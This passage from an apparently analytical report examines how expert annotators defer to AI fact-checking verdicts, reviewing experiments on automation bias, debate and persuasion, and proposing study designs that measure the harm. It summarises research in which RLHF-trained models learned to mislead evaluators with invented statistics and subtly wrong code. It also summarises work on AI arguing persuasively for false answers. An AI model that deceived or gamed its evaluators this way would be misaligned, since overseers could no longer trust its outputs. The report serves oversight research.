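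Lyberg drew an unexpected conclusion about who should do the checking. The share of errors left in the final data is

final error rate = first coder's error rate × share of errors that the checker misses.

Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 20% of cases and another in 10%, and checkers from either group miss half the errors. If the weaker coders code first and the better ones check their work, 10% of the final codes are wrong. If the better coders code first and the weaker ones check, 5% are wrong. Offices usually assign their best people to checking, and managers at Statistics Sweden resisted reversing the roles.

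The argument assumes that good coders are no better at checking than poor ones. Lyberg found the miss rate fairly stable, but the differences between sceptical and trusting participants in the emissions task suggest that it depends on the person. Even so, a benchmark team that economises on the first round of labelling takes a risk, because a later audit will miss some mistakes, including any that the verifier also makes.

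By 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely stopped showing checkers the earlier code. In the 1970 census, two coders separately coded part of the data, and a third stepped in only if they disagreed, which kept the extra cost down. Benchmark makers could use this method where claims are quick to check. It would still leave a few errors. In tests Lyberg cites, the majority code for occupation was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases.

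### Professional assessors editing AI judgements

Search researchers compare systems by how well they find relevant text, so they need people to judge which passages are relevant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) employs trained assessors, including retired intelligence analysts, for its yearly evaluations. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested what happens when such assessors edit an AI's judgements.

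GPT-4o first graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). On some topics, assessors judged every passage without help. On others, they saw only the passages that GPT-4o had graded 1 or higher, without the grades. On a third set, they saw passages selected the same way but sorted by grade, and knew, for example, which ones GPT-4o had found highly relevant.

The researchers then ranked 77 search runs using the assessors' judgements and again using the AI's. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. The scores are higher for systems that put relevant passages among their first 20 results.

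| What assessors saw | Topics | Correlation within each topic, on average | Correlation of overall rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages, no AI grades | 27 | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| AI's selection, no grades | 29 | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| AI's selection, with grades | 30 | 0.718 | 0.867 |

Some of the rise in the third column is automatic, because assessors never saw the passages that the AI discarded, and these count as irrelevant in both sets of judgements. But the correlation still rises by 0.10 between the last two rows, which differ only in the choice of topics and in whether assessors saw the grades. One would expect this if assessors shifted their judgements toward the grades they saw.

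A serious complication is that assessors chose which topics to judge and no topic appeared under two conditions, so the topics with visible grades may simply have been easier to agree on. When the researchers recalculated the figures from random subsets of topics, the ranges for the last two rows overlapped.

The assessors changed many of the AI's grades. They moved 182 passages down from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant", roughly 30% of those with the AI's top grade. On the topics where assessors worked unaided, the corresponding share was about 43%. Assessors who disagreed with the AI were not always right. On one topic where the AI had selected the passages, it gave the top grade to a passage that described the Roman general Marius through clues, without naming him, for a question about the changes he made. The assessor marked the passage irrelevant, although the AI had identified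 Marius correctly.

The overall rankings matched the AI's equally closely whether assessors worked unaided or edited its grades. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that having people edit AI judgements brings no obvious benefit over using the AI alone. That may be true when the goal is to rank systems, because errors on individual topics can average out. The conclusion is less reassuring for a benchmark of factual claims, where users may look up single labels and models may differ by only a few points.

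Errors cancel out only if they are not all in the same direction. Working alone, the assessors were usually stricter than the AI, and newer work suggests that AI judges often grade generously. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that several models consistently gave high grades to passages that did not meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence, and that a passage's length and surface wording could affect the grades. Assessors who drift toward such grades will repeat the same kind of mistake, and adding more topics won't remove it.

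### Specialists given wrong AI advice

Schroeder and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both caution that specialists may behave differently from crowdworkers. Radiologists are a good test case because they judge images for a living and their mistakes have serious consequences. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

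| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Only five radiologists were very experienced, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

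These percentages combine the help that good advice gives with the harm that bad advice does. In DeepFact's first audit, the experts' final answers were right on 92% of the known-answer items where the AI was right and 49% of those where it was wrong, a gap even wider than that of the most experienced radiologists. But the experts had first answered unaided, and were then right on 62% and 59% of these two groups of items, so most of the gap reflects correct advice that they accepted. They adopted only 17% of the wrong challenges. The radiologists' figures do not allow this separation, and they might have made some of their errors without the AI.

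The radiologists also saw the suggestion before giving a rating and had only the image to judge by, whereas DeepFact's experts gave their own answer first and could consult the literature. Either difference could explain why wrong advice seems to have done less damage in DeepFact, even if the PhD students are no more resistant to AI than doctors.

Expertise probably helps people catch some errors more than others. The crowdworkers in the emissions study did worst where they needed to understand an accounting rule, which a specialist would have known. A computer scientist may likewise notice that a report has wrongly called a set of questions multi-hop. But experts can't tell from their knowledge of the field which of two papers contains a particular statistic, so to catch a swapped citation they have to open the papers, just as crowdworkers do. Experts who trust the AI's verdict have as little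 reason to open them as crowdworkers who trust it.

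## When a wrong verdict comes with a convincing explanation

An AI verifier's explanation can direct an expert to the evidence that settles a dispute, but it can also make a wrong verdict look better supported than a right one.

### What the acceptance rule compares

Huang and colleagues ask auditors to accept a proposal if its rationale has better evidence or is more coherent. Auditors who don't open the sources can judge only coherence. They still see features that often accompany good evidence, such as length, exact figures, confident wording and citations, but a verifier can produce all of these for a wrong verdict too.

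The rule also fits poorly with the benchmark's labels. A claim counts as unsupported if the evidence for it is missing or weak, so when both rationales are poor, the right label is "unsupported", whichever rationale is better. An auditor who picks the better rationale will sometimes mark such a claim as supported.

A brief human rationale makes this worse. Suppose the claim is that drip irrigation cut water use by 40% on clay soils, but 40% was the trial's average for all soils. The expert correctly labels the claim "unsupported" and writes, "Clay figure is lower, see table." DeepFact's annotation screen prompted annotators for only a brief justification, so a note like this would be normal. The verifier returns "supported", names the trial, quotes the 40% from the trial's summary and cites two reviews that repeat the figure.

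Every statement in the verifier's rationale is accurate, and it cites three sources where the expert cites one. But the reviews only repeat the trial's figure, and none of the three passages is about clay. An auditor who only compares the rationale with the expert's note may well accept the challenge, but one who opens the table will reject it. The expert who wrote the note may remember the table, but a different auditor has only the note's five or six words to go on.

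### Mistakes that DeepFact-Eval argued well

In both of the DeepFact-Eval errors that Huang and colleagues print, the verifier's rationale describes the cited paper correctly.

One example is the error about reward models for long texts. Wu's paper credits Zhang's team with proposing such a model, although the team trained none. A labeller who opens the cited paper therefore finds the wrong verdict more convincing.

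The other case concerns the sentence that wrongly called all of an AI agent's test questions multi-hop. DeepFact-Eval confirmed the sentence's other details and cited the agent's paper, while the expert's printed objection cites nothing. The verifier's argument looks stronger if one counts confirmed details or citations. But the expert is right, because one wrong part makes the whole sentence unsupported. The verifier doesn't discuss the word "multi-hop" in its rationale.

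According to Huang's team, DeepFact-Eval can miss a crucial source, misread a source that closely matches the claim, or overlook a small claim inside a long sentence. An auditor can't reliably find such gaps by reading the rationale more carefully. It is safer to first list what the sentence asserts, then see which parts the rationale covers.

Human rationales can also look stronger than they are. One report stated that 75% of US participants in the PILLAR trial preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert justified the label "contradictory" by arguing that the trial was not due to finish until December 2025, so it could not have had final results in 2024. But a trial can publish interim results. The expert also found that the press release cited in the report doesn't mention the trial, so the citation is wrong, but the finding could still be true. These arguments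 support "inconclusive" better than "contradictory". The choice between the two labels stops mattering to the verdict when the team merges them, but the weak argument stays in the benchmark.

### Explanations compared with sources

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured what an explanation adds when people can already read its sources. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written using Wikipedia and meant to fool others.

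One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both the passages and the explanation, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite answers. ChatGPT wrote the explanations from the same ten passages, and its single explanations were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often people judged correctly when the single explanation was right and when it was wrong.

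| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help, and worse than a coin toss. You can't see this from overall accuracy or speed, which both slightly or clearly favoured explanations over passages. Accuracy was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, and people with explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half.

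DeepFact's experts could read the verifier's argument and open its sources, so their situation was closest to that of the group given both passages and explanations. That group spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so its members probably read the passages. Even so, they got only 43% right when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, the difference could be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that access to sources cancels the effect of a wrong explanation.

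On these figures, explanations produce more correct labels than passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. For an audit, the relevant figure is the verifier's accuracy in disputes, which can be lower than its overall accuracy. In DeepFact's first audit, the AI was right on 73% of the known-answer items but in only 63% of the disputes over them. If the AI had been right 63% of the time, Si and colleagues' crowdworkers would have done slightly better with passages than with explanations.

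The experiment used GPT-3.5, and some of its mistakes were easy to spot. Among people who saw only an explanation and rightly overruled the model, 41% had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, the model rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave those same facts. More consistent models give readers fewer such clues.

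### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that ordinary training can remove these clues without making a model more accurate. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually using a second model in place of the human raters.

On a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, computing students had ten minutes to test the model's program and decide whether it was correct. For this task, the model was rewarded when its program passed two simple tests, chosen to imitate the checks people made. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

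| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the results, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

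Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

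Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether their answers were actually correct. These models misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the choice of reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem. All the models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time, so the effect on DeepFact's experts could be much smaller.

DeepFact-Eval runs existing models through a fixed routine, so it didn't learn from the experts' decisions. But an audit records which of two rationales an expert preferred, which is the kind of data such training needs. A developer who trained a verifier on these preferences would be rewarding it for winning disputes, including those it won because an auditor hadn't opened the sources. Rewarding correct verdicts on known-answer items would avoid this, provided the developer kept separate items for testing.

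### Persuasion toward false answers

Newer experiments measure how often people are persuaded by an AI that deliberately argues for something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chat partner steered them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

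| Quiz takers' partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% correct | 55.1% correct |
| Person paid to persuade | 78.0% correct | 62.4% correct |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right, so Claude's wrong arguments led people to miss about one in five of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. DeepFact's experts gave up their correct label in 17% of wrong challenges, a similar rate, although they could look things up and the quiz takers could not.

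Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. When the team analysed several features of the messages together, length no longer clearly predicted whether people complied, but extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" did. This is a correlation, and such words may just accompany other persuasive features. But it suggests that cutting a verifier's rationale to the length of the expert's may not be enough to make the comparison fair.

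As the quiz went on, people's compliance with Claude's wrong arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, while their compliance with its right ones did not change significantly. An expert who catches a few of a verifier's mistakes might also get better at resisting its wrong arguments.

In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI disputed a correct answer that each participant had been about 95% sure of. A single line naming the wrong answer persuaded 17% of participants, and a conversation persuaded 42%. The gap reflects both the AI's arguments and its ability to respond to each doubt. A rationale in an audit contains arguments but can't respond to doubts, so its effect may lie between those of the single line and the conversation.

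True arguments had an advantage only when people knew something about the question. Participants' first conversations were about questions they had answered confidently. In these, the AI persuaded 84% of the people it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions people were least sure of, false arguments worked about as well as true ones. Organisers could therefore use experts' confidence ratings from round 0 to pick out disputes that need more careful review.

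### Three wrong challenges to one correct label

An auditor who resists most wrong arguments may still give in to one of them if they keep coming. In DeepFact's first audit, experts accepted 4 of 23 wrong challenges on known-answer items. If a correct label faces three wrong challenges, each with this chance of success, the probability that at least one overturns it is

1 − (19/23)³ ≈ 44%.

Because the rate comes from only 23 cases, the true probability could be from about 20% to 75%. The calculation assumes that all three verifiers are wrong about the item, that the outcomes are independent, and that the acceptance rate stays the same.

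Independence is doubtful, because an expert who rejected a challenge after opening the decisive source will probably reject the same mistake again. If some labels are easier to overturn than others, but each label's chance of being overturned stays constant, the probability is below 44%. In the extreme case, where 17% of labels are overturned by the first wrong challenge and the rest never are, it stays at 17%. The rate may also change as experts get to know a claim better or as stronger verifiers write more convincing arguments for their mistakes.

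A later verifier that gets the item right can also restore the label. The table assumes that experts accept correct challenges 80% of the time, as they did in round 1.

| Verdicts in the three rounds | Chance that the final label is wrong |
|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | 44% |
| right, wrong, wrong | 32% |
| wrong, right, wrong | 20% |
| wrong, wrong, right | 6% |

A correct verdict protects the label best when it comes last, so it makes sense to run the strongest verifier last, as DeepFact did. The risk for a typical label is much lower than 44%. If each verifier were right 73% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, about 7% of initially correct labels would be wrong after three rounds.

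But similar verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and a later verifier won't dispute a wrongly adopted label if it agrees with it. Wrongly adopted labels are therefore the least likely to be correctly challenged.

### When the AI's rationale is the one to beat

The 80% rate used for restoring a label may be too high. In round 1, experts weighed correct challenges against rationales they had written themselves. After a wrong adoption, they would have to find a correct challenge more convincing than the verifier's full argument and citations. If experts restored the label only half the time, the risk in the last row of the table would rise from 6% to 16%. But experts may find it easier to abandon an AI's reasoning than their own. Huang and colleagues don't report how often experts reversed an earlier adoption, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

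The algorithm also makes no use of successful defences, because a rejected challenge leaves the rationale on file unchanged. Even if an expert works out why a challenge fails, the next verifier can still make the same argument against the same short rationale. Organisers could add the reason for each rejection to the entry, and show auditors any human rationale that an AI's has replaced. Later auditors would then see the best case for each label, not just the rationale that won most recently.

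### Showing the sources without the verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that human raters may always defer to an assistant that has "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested ways of showing raters less of an AI's output. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and got only 60.5% right.

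Unaided raters got 69.3% of these sentences right. Raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, got 73.3%. This was the only display that significantly improved accuracy. Search results alone made no difference, so the improvement apparently came from the AI's choice of passages.

Raters who saw the quotations but not the AI's verdict were 79.3% accurate when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, which is not a significant difference. (The unaided figures are slightly inconsistent, since they imply an overall accuracy of about 67%.) Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

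Hiding the explanation therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points when the AI was right, close to the eight-point drop in Si and colleagues' experiment. That loss is reasonable to accept if the verifier is often wrong in disputes, but less so if it is nearly always right.

The benefit didn't last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. Experts in an audit also gain practice, so a display that works in the first round may need retesting before the third.

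The team got its best results by using the AI's answer wherever it was confident and the majority vote of raters with quotations elsewhere. This method scored 91.3% on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It is a good way to rate sentences but a poor way to build a benchmark for fact-checkers, because the AI's own answers would be the labels for 85% of the items, and the AI would score perfectly on those items even where it was wrong.

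Nor would quotations have prevented the mistake about reward models, because an accurate quotation from Wu's paper is itself misleading.

### Arguments for both sides

Another remedy is to have the AI argue for each answer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. On these figures, two-sided explanations produce more correct labels only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

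People who saw ChatGPT argue both for and against a claim most often chose the side that sounded stronger, which accounted for 42% of the reasons they gave. This fails when the AI invents facts. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, ChatGPT ranked him third when arguing for it and fifth when arguing against it. A reader with no source can't tell which is right. In another 27% of reasons, people noted that the two explanations agreed, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong side. Better models would make this mistake less often, so their two-sided explanations might help readers less.

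Jain and colleagues tried a similar one-turn debate, in which raters saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Showing both outputs avoided the harm that a single full output caused when the AI was wrong, but also lost the benefit when the AI was right. Raters did no better than they did unaided, and significantly worse than those who saw only the quotations.

Earlier research on debate was more encouraging. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which judges were more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after hearing one AI adviser. But the single adviser argued for the right or wrong answer at random, so half its advice was wrong. A verifier that is usually right would be harder to beat. Jain and colleagues also note that debate has helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not, whereas an expert auditor can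 open the sources.

Recchia and colleagues worry that debate may work less well on harder questions, where AI debaters may rely on shortcuts that they can't fully explain. They also point out that a judge can reject a wrong solution without finding what is wrong with it. Their datasets, which cover subjects from surgery to programming, therefore include expert notes on the errors in flawed solutions. One subset contains arguments with the right verdict, that a program is wrong, but the wrong reason for it. DeepFact's organisers know which error they planted in each of 120 sentences, so they could run a similar check by counting how many of the accepted rationales identify the planted error.

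An audit already presents two sides, but the expert's may be a hurried note and the AI verifier's a polished argument. The organisers could ask a second AI to write the best case for the expert's label, matching the verifier's length and style. This would remove the unfair advantage of better writing, but Si and colleagues' results suggest that experts would also reject more correct challenges.

### Making experts write their own reason

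From round 2, DeepFact requires experts to write a rationale for each change, but there is little evidence that this guards against convincing explanations for wrong verdicts. Participants in the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues also gave written reasons for their decisions, and wrong AI arguments still misled many of them. Neither study had a comparison group that gave no written reasons, so the requirement may have helped a little or not at all.

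The reasons that Si and colleagues collected show that people can easily meet such a requirement without checking anything. Many wrote that ChatGPT's explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. An expert can likewise paraphrase the verifier's rationale without checking it.

Organisers could ask experts for evidence that the rationale doesn't already contain. An expert changing a verdict to "supported" could be asked to list each factual part of the sentence with the passage that establishes it, and would then have to find a source for "multi-hop". For a claim about what researchers did, the passage would have to come from their own paper, which would lead the expert from Wu's description to Zhang's work. This would take longer than writing a brief justification, so a team with a tight budget could require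 it only where the expert was originally uncertain or where a challenge would replace a human rationale with an AI's.

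## Tests that can detect deference

Huang and colleagues expected that revisiting the same claims would encourage people to reconsider them carefully, so DeepFact's experts might have found some of their mistakes without help. Only a group that rechecked the claims without the AI could show how much of the rise from 60.8% to 80.4% in the first audit came from the AI's output.

Radiology researchers met this problem when they tested software that marks suspicious areas on scans. In a 2003 mammography study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, readers always saw the images without the software first. The researchers doubted that a second viewing would improve accuracy by itself, because readers worked quickly and remembering an image does not necessarily help someone interpret it. This is reasonable for a quick look at a mammogram but less convincing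 for a claim that takes 25 minutes to research, because an expert who returns to the claim may open a paper they skipped the first time. A 2026 study of chest X-rays, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, has the same problem. Six radiologists read each case unaided just before reading it with software, and the analysis did not adjust for repeated exposure.

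*Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* used a better design. Experienced readers interpreted the same colon scans unaided, with software from the start, and with software after a first reading. The order was random and the readings were at least a month apart, so practice could not favour one method. The FDA, the US medical regulator, recommends well-controlled studies of such software in its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which notes that results may depend on when readers see the software's marks.

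### The effect of a wrong verdict

A comparison with an unaided second look gives a causal measure of deference:

harm = P(wrong label | wrong verdict shown) − P(wrong label | unaided second look)

The matching measure for correct verdicts is

benefit = P(right label | right verdict shown) − P(right label | unaided second look).

Each test compares similar annotators on the same items. In DeepFact's first audit, when the AI wrongly challenged a correct label, experts gave up the label 17% of the time. If they would have changed 5% of those labels when rechecking them without any AI, the AI's challenges caused the loss of a further 12 percentage points. That loss can reflect careless checking as well as deference, since an annotator may open a source and misread it in the way the AI suggests.

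*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the comparison matters. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. They worked without AI on some items and saw GPT-4's verdict, with or without its reasons, on others. The table gives the tutors' error rates.

| GPT-4's verdict | No AI shown | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
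|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |

On items the AI got wrong, seeing its bare verdicts raised the tutors' error rate from 51.6% to 66%, so the verdicts did about 14 points of harm. Counting every wrong answer that matched the AI's as over-reliance would give the full 66%, which includes errors tutors make without AI. When the AI also gave reasons, the harm was 23 points and the benefit was 9.5 points.

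The AI was right on 80% of items, so these two effects nearly cancelled out, and the tutors' accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.6%. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies only test whether people do better with AI than alone. Here that test would show a three-point gain and hide both larger effects.

Chen and colleagues' participants did not label the items before seeing the verdicts, so the experiment compares first judgments. In an audit, the expert has already chosen a label, and people tend to stick to their first answers. In data from Berger and colleagues, people who had answered correctly and then saw a wrong AI verdict adopted it 20% of the time. A second person who judged such cases without seeing the verdict gave the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. Using the second person as the baseline would put the harm at minus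 33 percentage points, wrongly implying that bad advice reduced errors. The comparison group must therefore also label first and then look again.

### A full experiment

The experiment uses items with known answers. The organisers run the verifier on all of them in advance, so they know where it is right and wrong.

1. Each expert labels every item alone and records a confidence level.
2. For each expert, software randomly assigns each item to one of the four conditions below.
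3. The expert looks at the item again, gives a final label and cites the passage that settled it.

| Condition | What the expert sees at the second look |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Only the expert's own label and notes |
| Verdict only | The verifier's actual verdict as well |
| Verdict and rationale | The verifier's actual verdict and rationale as well |
| Planted | A deliberately wrong verdict as well, with a rationale of matching length and style |

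Experts get the same time in every condition and see the conditions mixed together. The unaided items should include some that the verifier agrees with, so that experts can't infer its verdict.

The clearest evidence of deference comes from comparing the verdict-only and unaided conditions on items the verifier got wrong. A bare verdict contains no argument, so extra errors mean that experts gave weight to the AI's answer itself. Comparing verdicts with and without a rationale shows what the rationale adds, which for Chen and colleagues' tutors was nine points of harm and five of benefit. The planted condition measures harm on items the verifier would have got right.

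Organisers can also compare the planted condition with the verifier's actual output on items where it was right. One expert then sees a right verdict and another sees a wrong one on the same item, which removes differences in difficulty. These differences can be large. The tutors' error rate was 45 points higher with wrong bare verdicts than with right ones, but the gap between the same two groups of items was already 26.5 points without AI, because the items that GPT-4 got wrong were also harder for people. Only 19 points of the gap came from the verdicts.

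The swap measures how far verdicts move labels in total:

sway = P(right label | right verdict) − P(right label | wrong verdict) = benefit + harm.

Organisers can measure sway without an unaided group, because the unaided rate cancels out of the sum, but they need that group to separate benefit from harm. Sway is 100 points for experts who always follow the AI and zero for experts who reach the same label whatever the AI's verdict. A sway of 30 points does not mean that experts deferred on 30% of items, because a correct verdict may have led them to good evidence.

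Seeing one version of an item can influence how an expert judges the other, so a swap needs at least two qualified experts per item. DeepFact apparently had one expert per field. A team with so few specialists could use claims that more people are qualified to check.

To make planted rationales convincing, the organisers can ask the same verifier to argue for the wrong answer from real sources, matching the number of citations and the level of confidence of its genuine rationales. People who don't know the answers should then try to pick out the planted rationales, and the organisers should rewrite any that these people identify. The planted verdicts should include both false sentences marked as supported and true sentences marked as unsupported. Otherwise an expert who is merely suspicious or lenient could pass the test.

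The experiment also needs the verifier's natural mistakes. These often come from misleading evidence, which may mislead the expert too. In DeepFact's example about reward models, the cited paper misdescribed another team's work. A verifier told to defend a wrong answer may have no such evidence, which could make its argument easier to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly points out that Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a real product.

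Natural errors are scarce, though. DeepFact's first verifier was wrong on 39 of the 143 known-answer items, and a better verifier would make fewer errors. If experts accept planted and natural errors at similar rates, the organisers can rely more on planted ones.

The same experiment can test whether it matters that the verdict comes from an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms learned in only half the cases whether the first reader was a person or an AI. An audit could reveal the verdict's source on randomly chosen items.

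### How many judgements it takes

Suppose experts abandon 10% of their correct labels after an unaided second look and 20% after a wrong verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196 judgements.

This assumes that every judgement is independent. Judgements by one annotator tend to resemble each other, so 20 judgements from one person tell us less than one judgement from each of 20 people. If each annotator makes m judgements and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of

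1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 judgements per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and each condition needs about 380 judgements. Beck and colleagues planned their emissions experiment using a factor of 1.25, which they based on earlier annotations of similar tables. With ten tables per person, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03.

The larger figure applies when each annotator works in only one condition. If everyone works in all four, a careless annotator adds errors to every condition, and much of the effect cancels out when the conditions are compared. The requirement then falls toward 200, unless annotators differ greatly in how strongly the AI influences them. However, 200 judgements from five experts would still be weak evidence about other experts.

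DeepFact's table contains 23 cases in which a wrong verdict contradicted a correct label. Even with 23 matching unaided cases, a study would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 10% in unaided cases to 20% after wrong verdicts. The rate after wrong verdicts would have to reach about 44% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

The main obstacle is the amount of expert time needed. Experts can wrongly adopt the verifier's answer only when their first label was correct, and DeepFact's experts got 60.8% right, so collecting 400 correct first labels, enough for two conditions of 200, would take about 660 attempts. At up to 25 minutes each, experts could spend 275 hours before the second look began. The whole DeepFact project took just over 400 hours. Organisers could save time by using claims that are quicker to check or by pooling results from several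 benchmarks.

Asking for confidence on a continuous scale can also get more information from each judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes weight of advice, which measures how far people move toward the AI's answer. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a claim is supported, sees the verdict "unsupported" and drops to 60%. The expert has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's answer, although the label stays the same.

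### Allowing for careless annotators and hard items

Random assignment makes the conditions comparable on average, but by chance one may still get more of the hard items or careless annotators. A regression can allow for this:

log-odds of a wrong label = baseline + condition + annotator + item.

The odds are the chance of a wrong label divided by the chance of a right one. The annotator term is higher for people who make more mistakes in every condition, and the item term is higher for claims that more people get wrong. The condition term estimates how much a verdict changes the odds for the same person on the same item. The model should treat the annotator and item terms as draws from wider populations, which makes estimates for people or items with few judgements less extreme.

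Changes in odds are hard to interpret. If the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of a wrong label increase by a factor of 2.25, the same as for a rise from 40% to 60%. The organisers should therefore also report the average difference in percentage points.

The basic model assumes that a verdict multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. With enough data, the organisers can let this effect vary between annotators, to see whether one very deferential person is producing the group average. They can also let it vary with the order of the items, to see whether experts defer more as they get used to the verifier.

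### Clues without an experiment

Many benchmark teams will not run an experiment of this size, but their software can record behaviour that may point to deference.

Time per item is easy to record but hard to interpret. It did not predict accuracy on single items in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and Schroeder and colleagues' annotators slowed down even though they adopted most suggestions. Chen and colleagues' tutors spent 5.9 seconds per item when they saw only the AI's verdict and 10.3 seconds when they also saw its reasons. They did worse with reasons when the AI was wrong, so they probably spent the extra time reading its argument rather than testing it. Very short times are more informative, because an expert who accepts a challenge in 20 seconds has not read a new paper.

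A log of which sources the expert opened is more direct evidence of checking. However, experts may remember a paper from an earlier round and not reopen it, or open one without reading it. The log should also record whether the expert opened the source that settles the question, which may not be the one the claim cites. There is little research on how well such logs predict wrong labels, but a team can test its own log on items with known answers. If experts accept wrong verdicts just as often when they have opened the decisive source as when they haven't, the log is a poor measure of checking.

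Copied wording can show that an expert used the AI's rationale. Two people who describe the same study will also share some words, so the organisers need rationales written without AI for comparison. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* made such a comparison in a clinical trial. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians had not directly adopted the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against widespread copying, but a physician or an annotator can accept an AI's conclusion and write it up in their own words.

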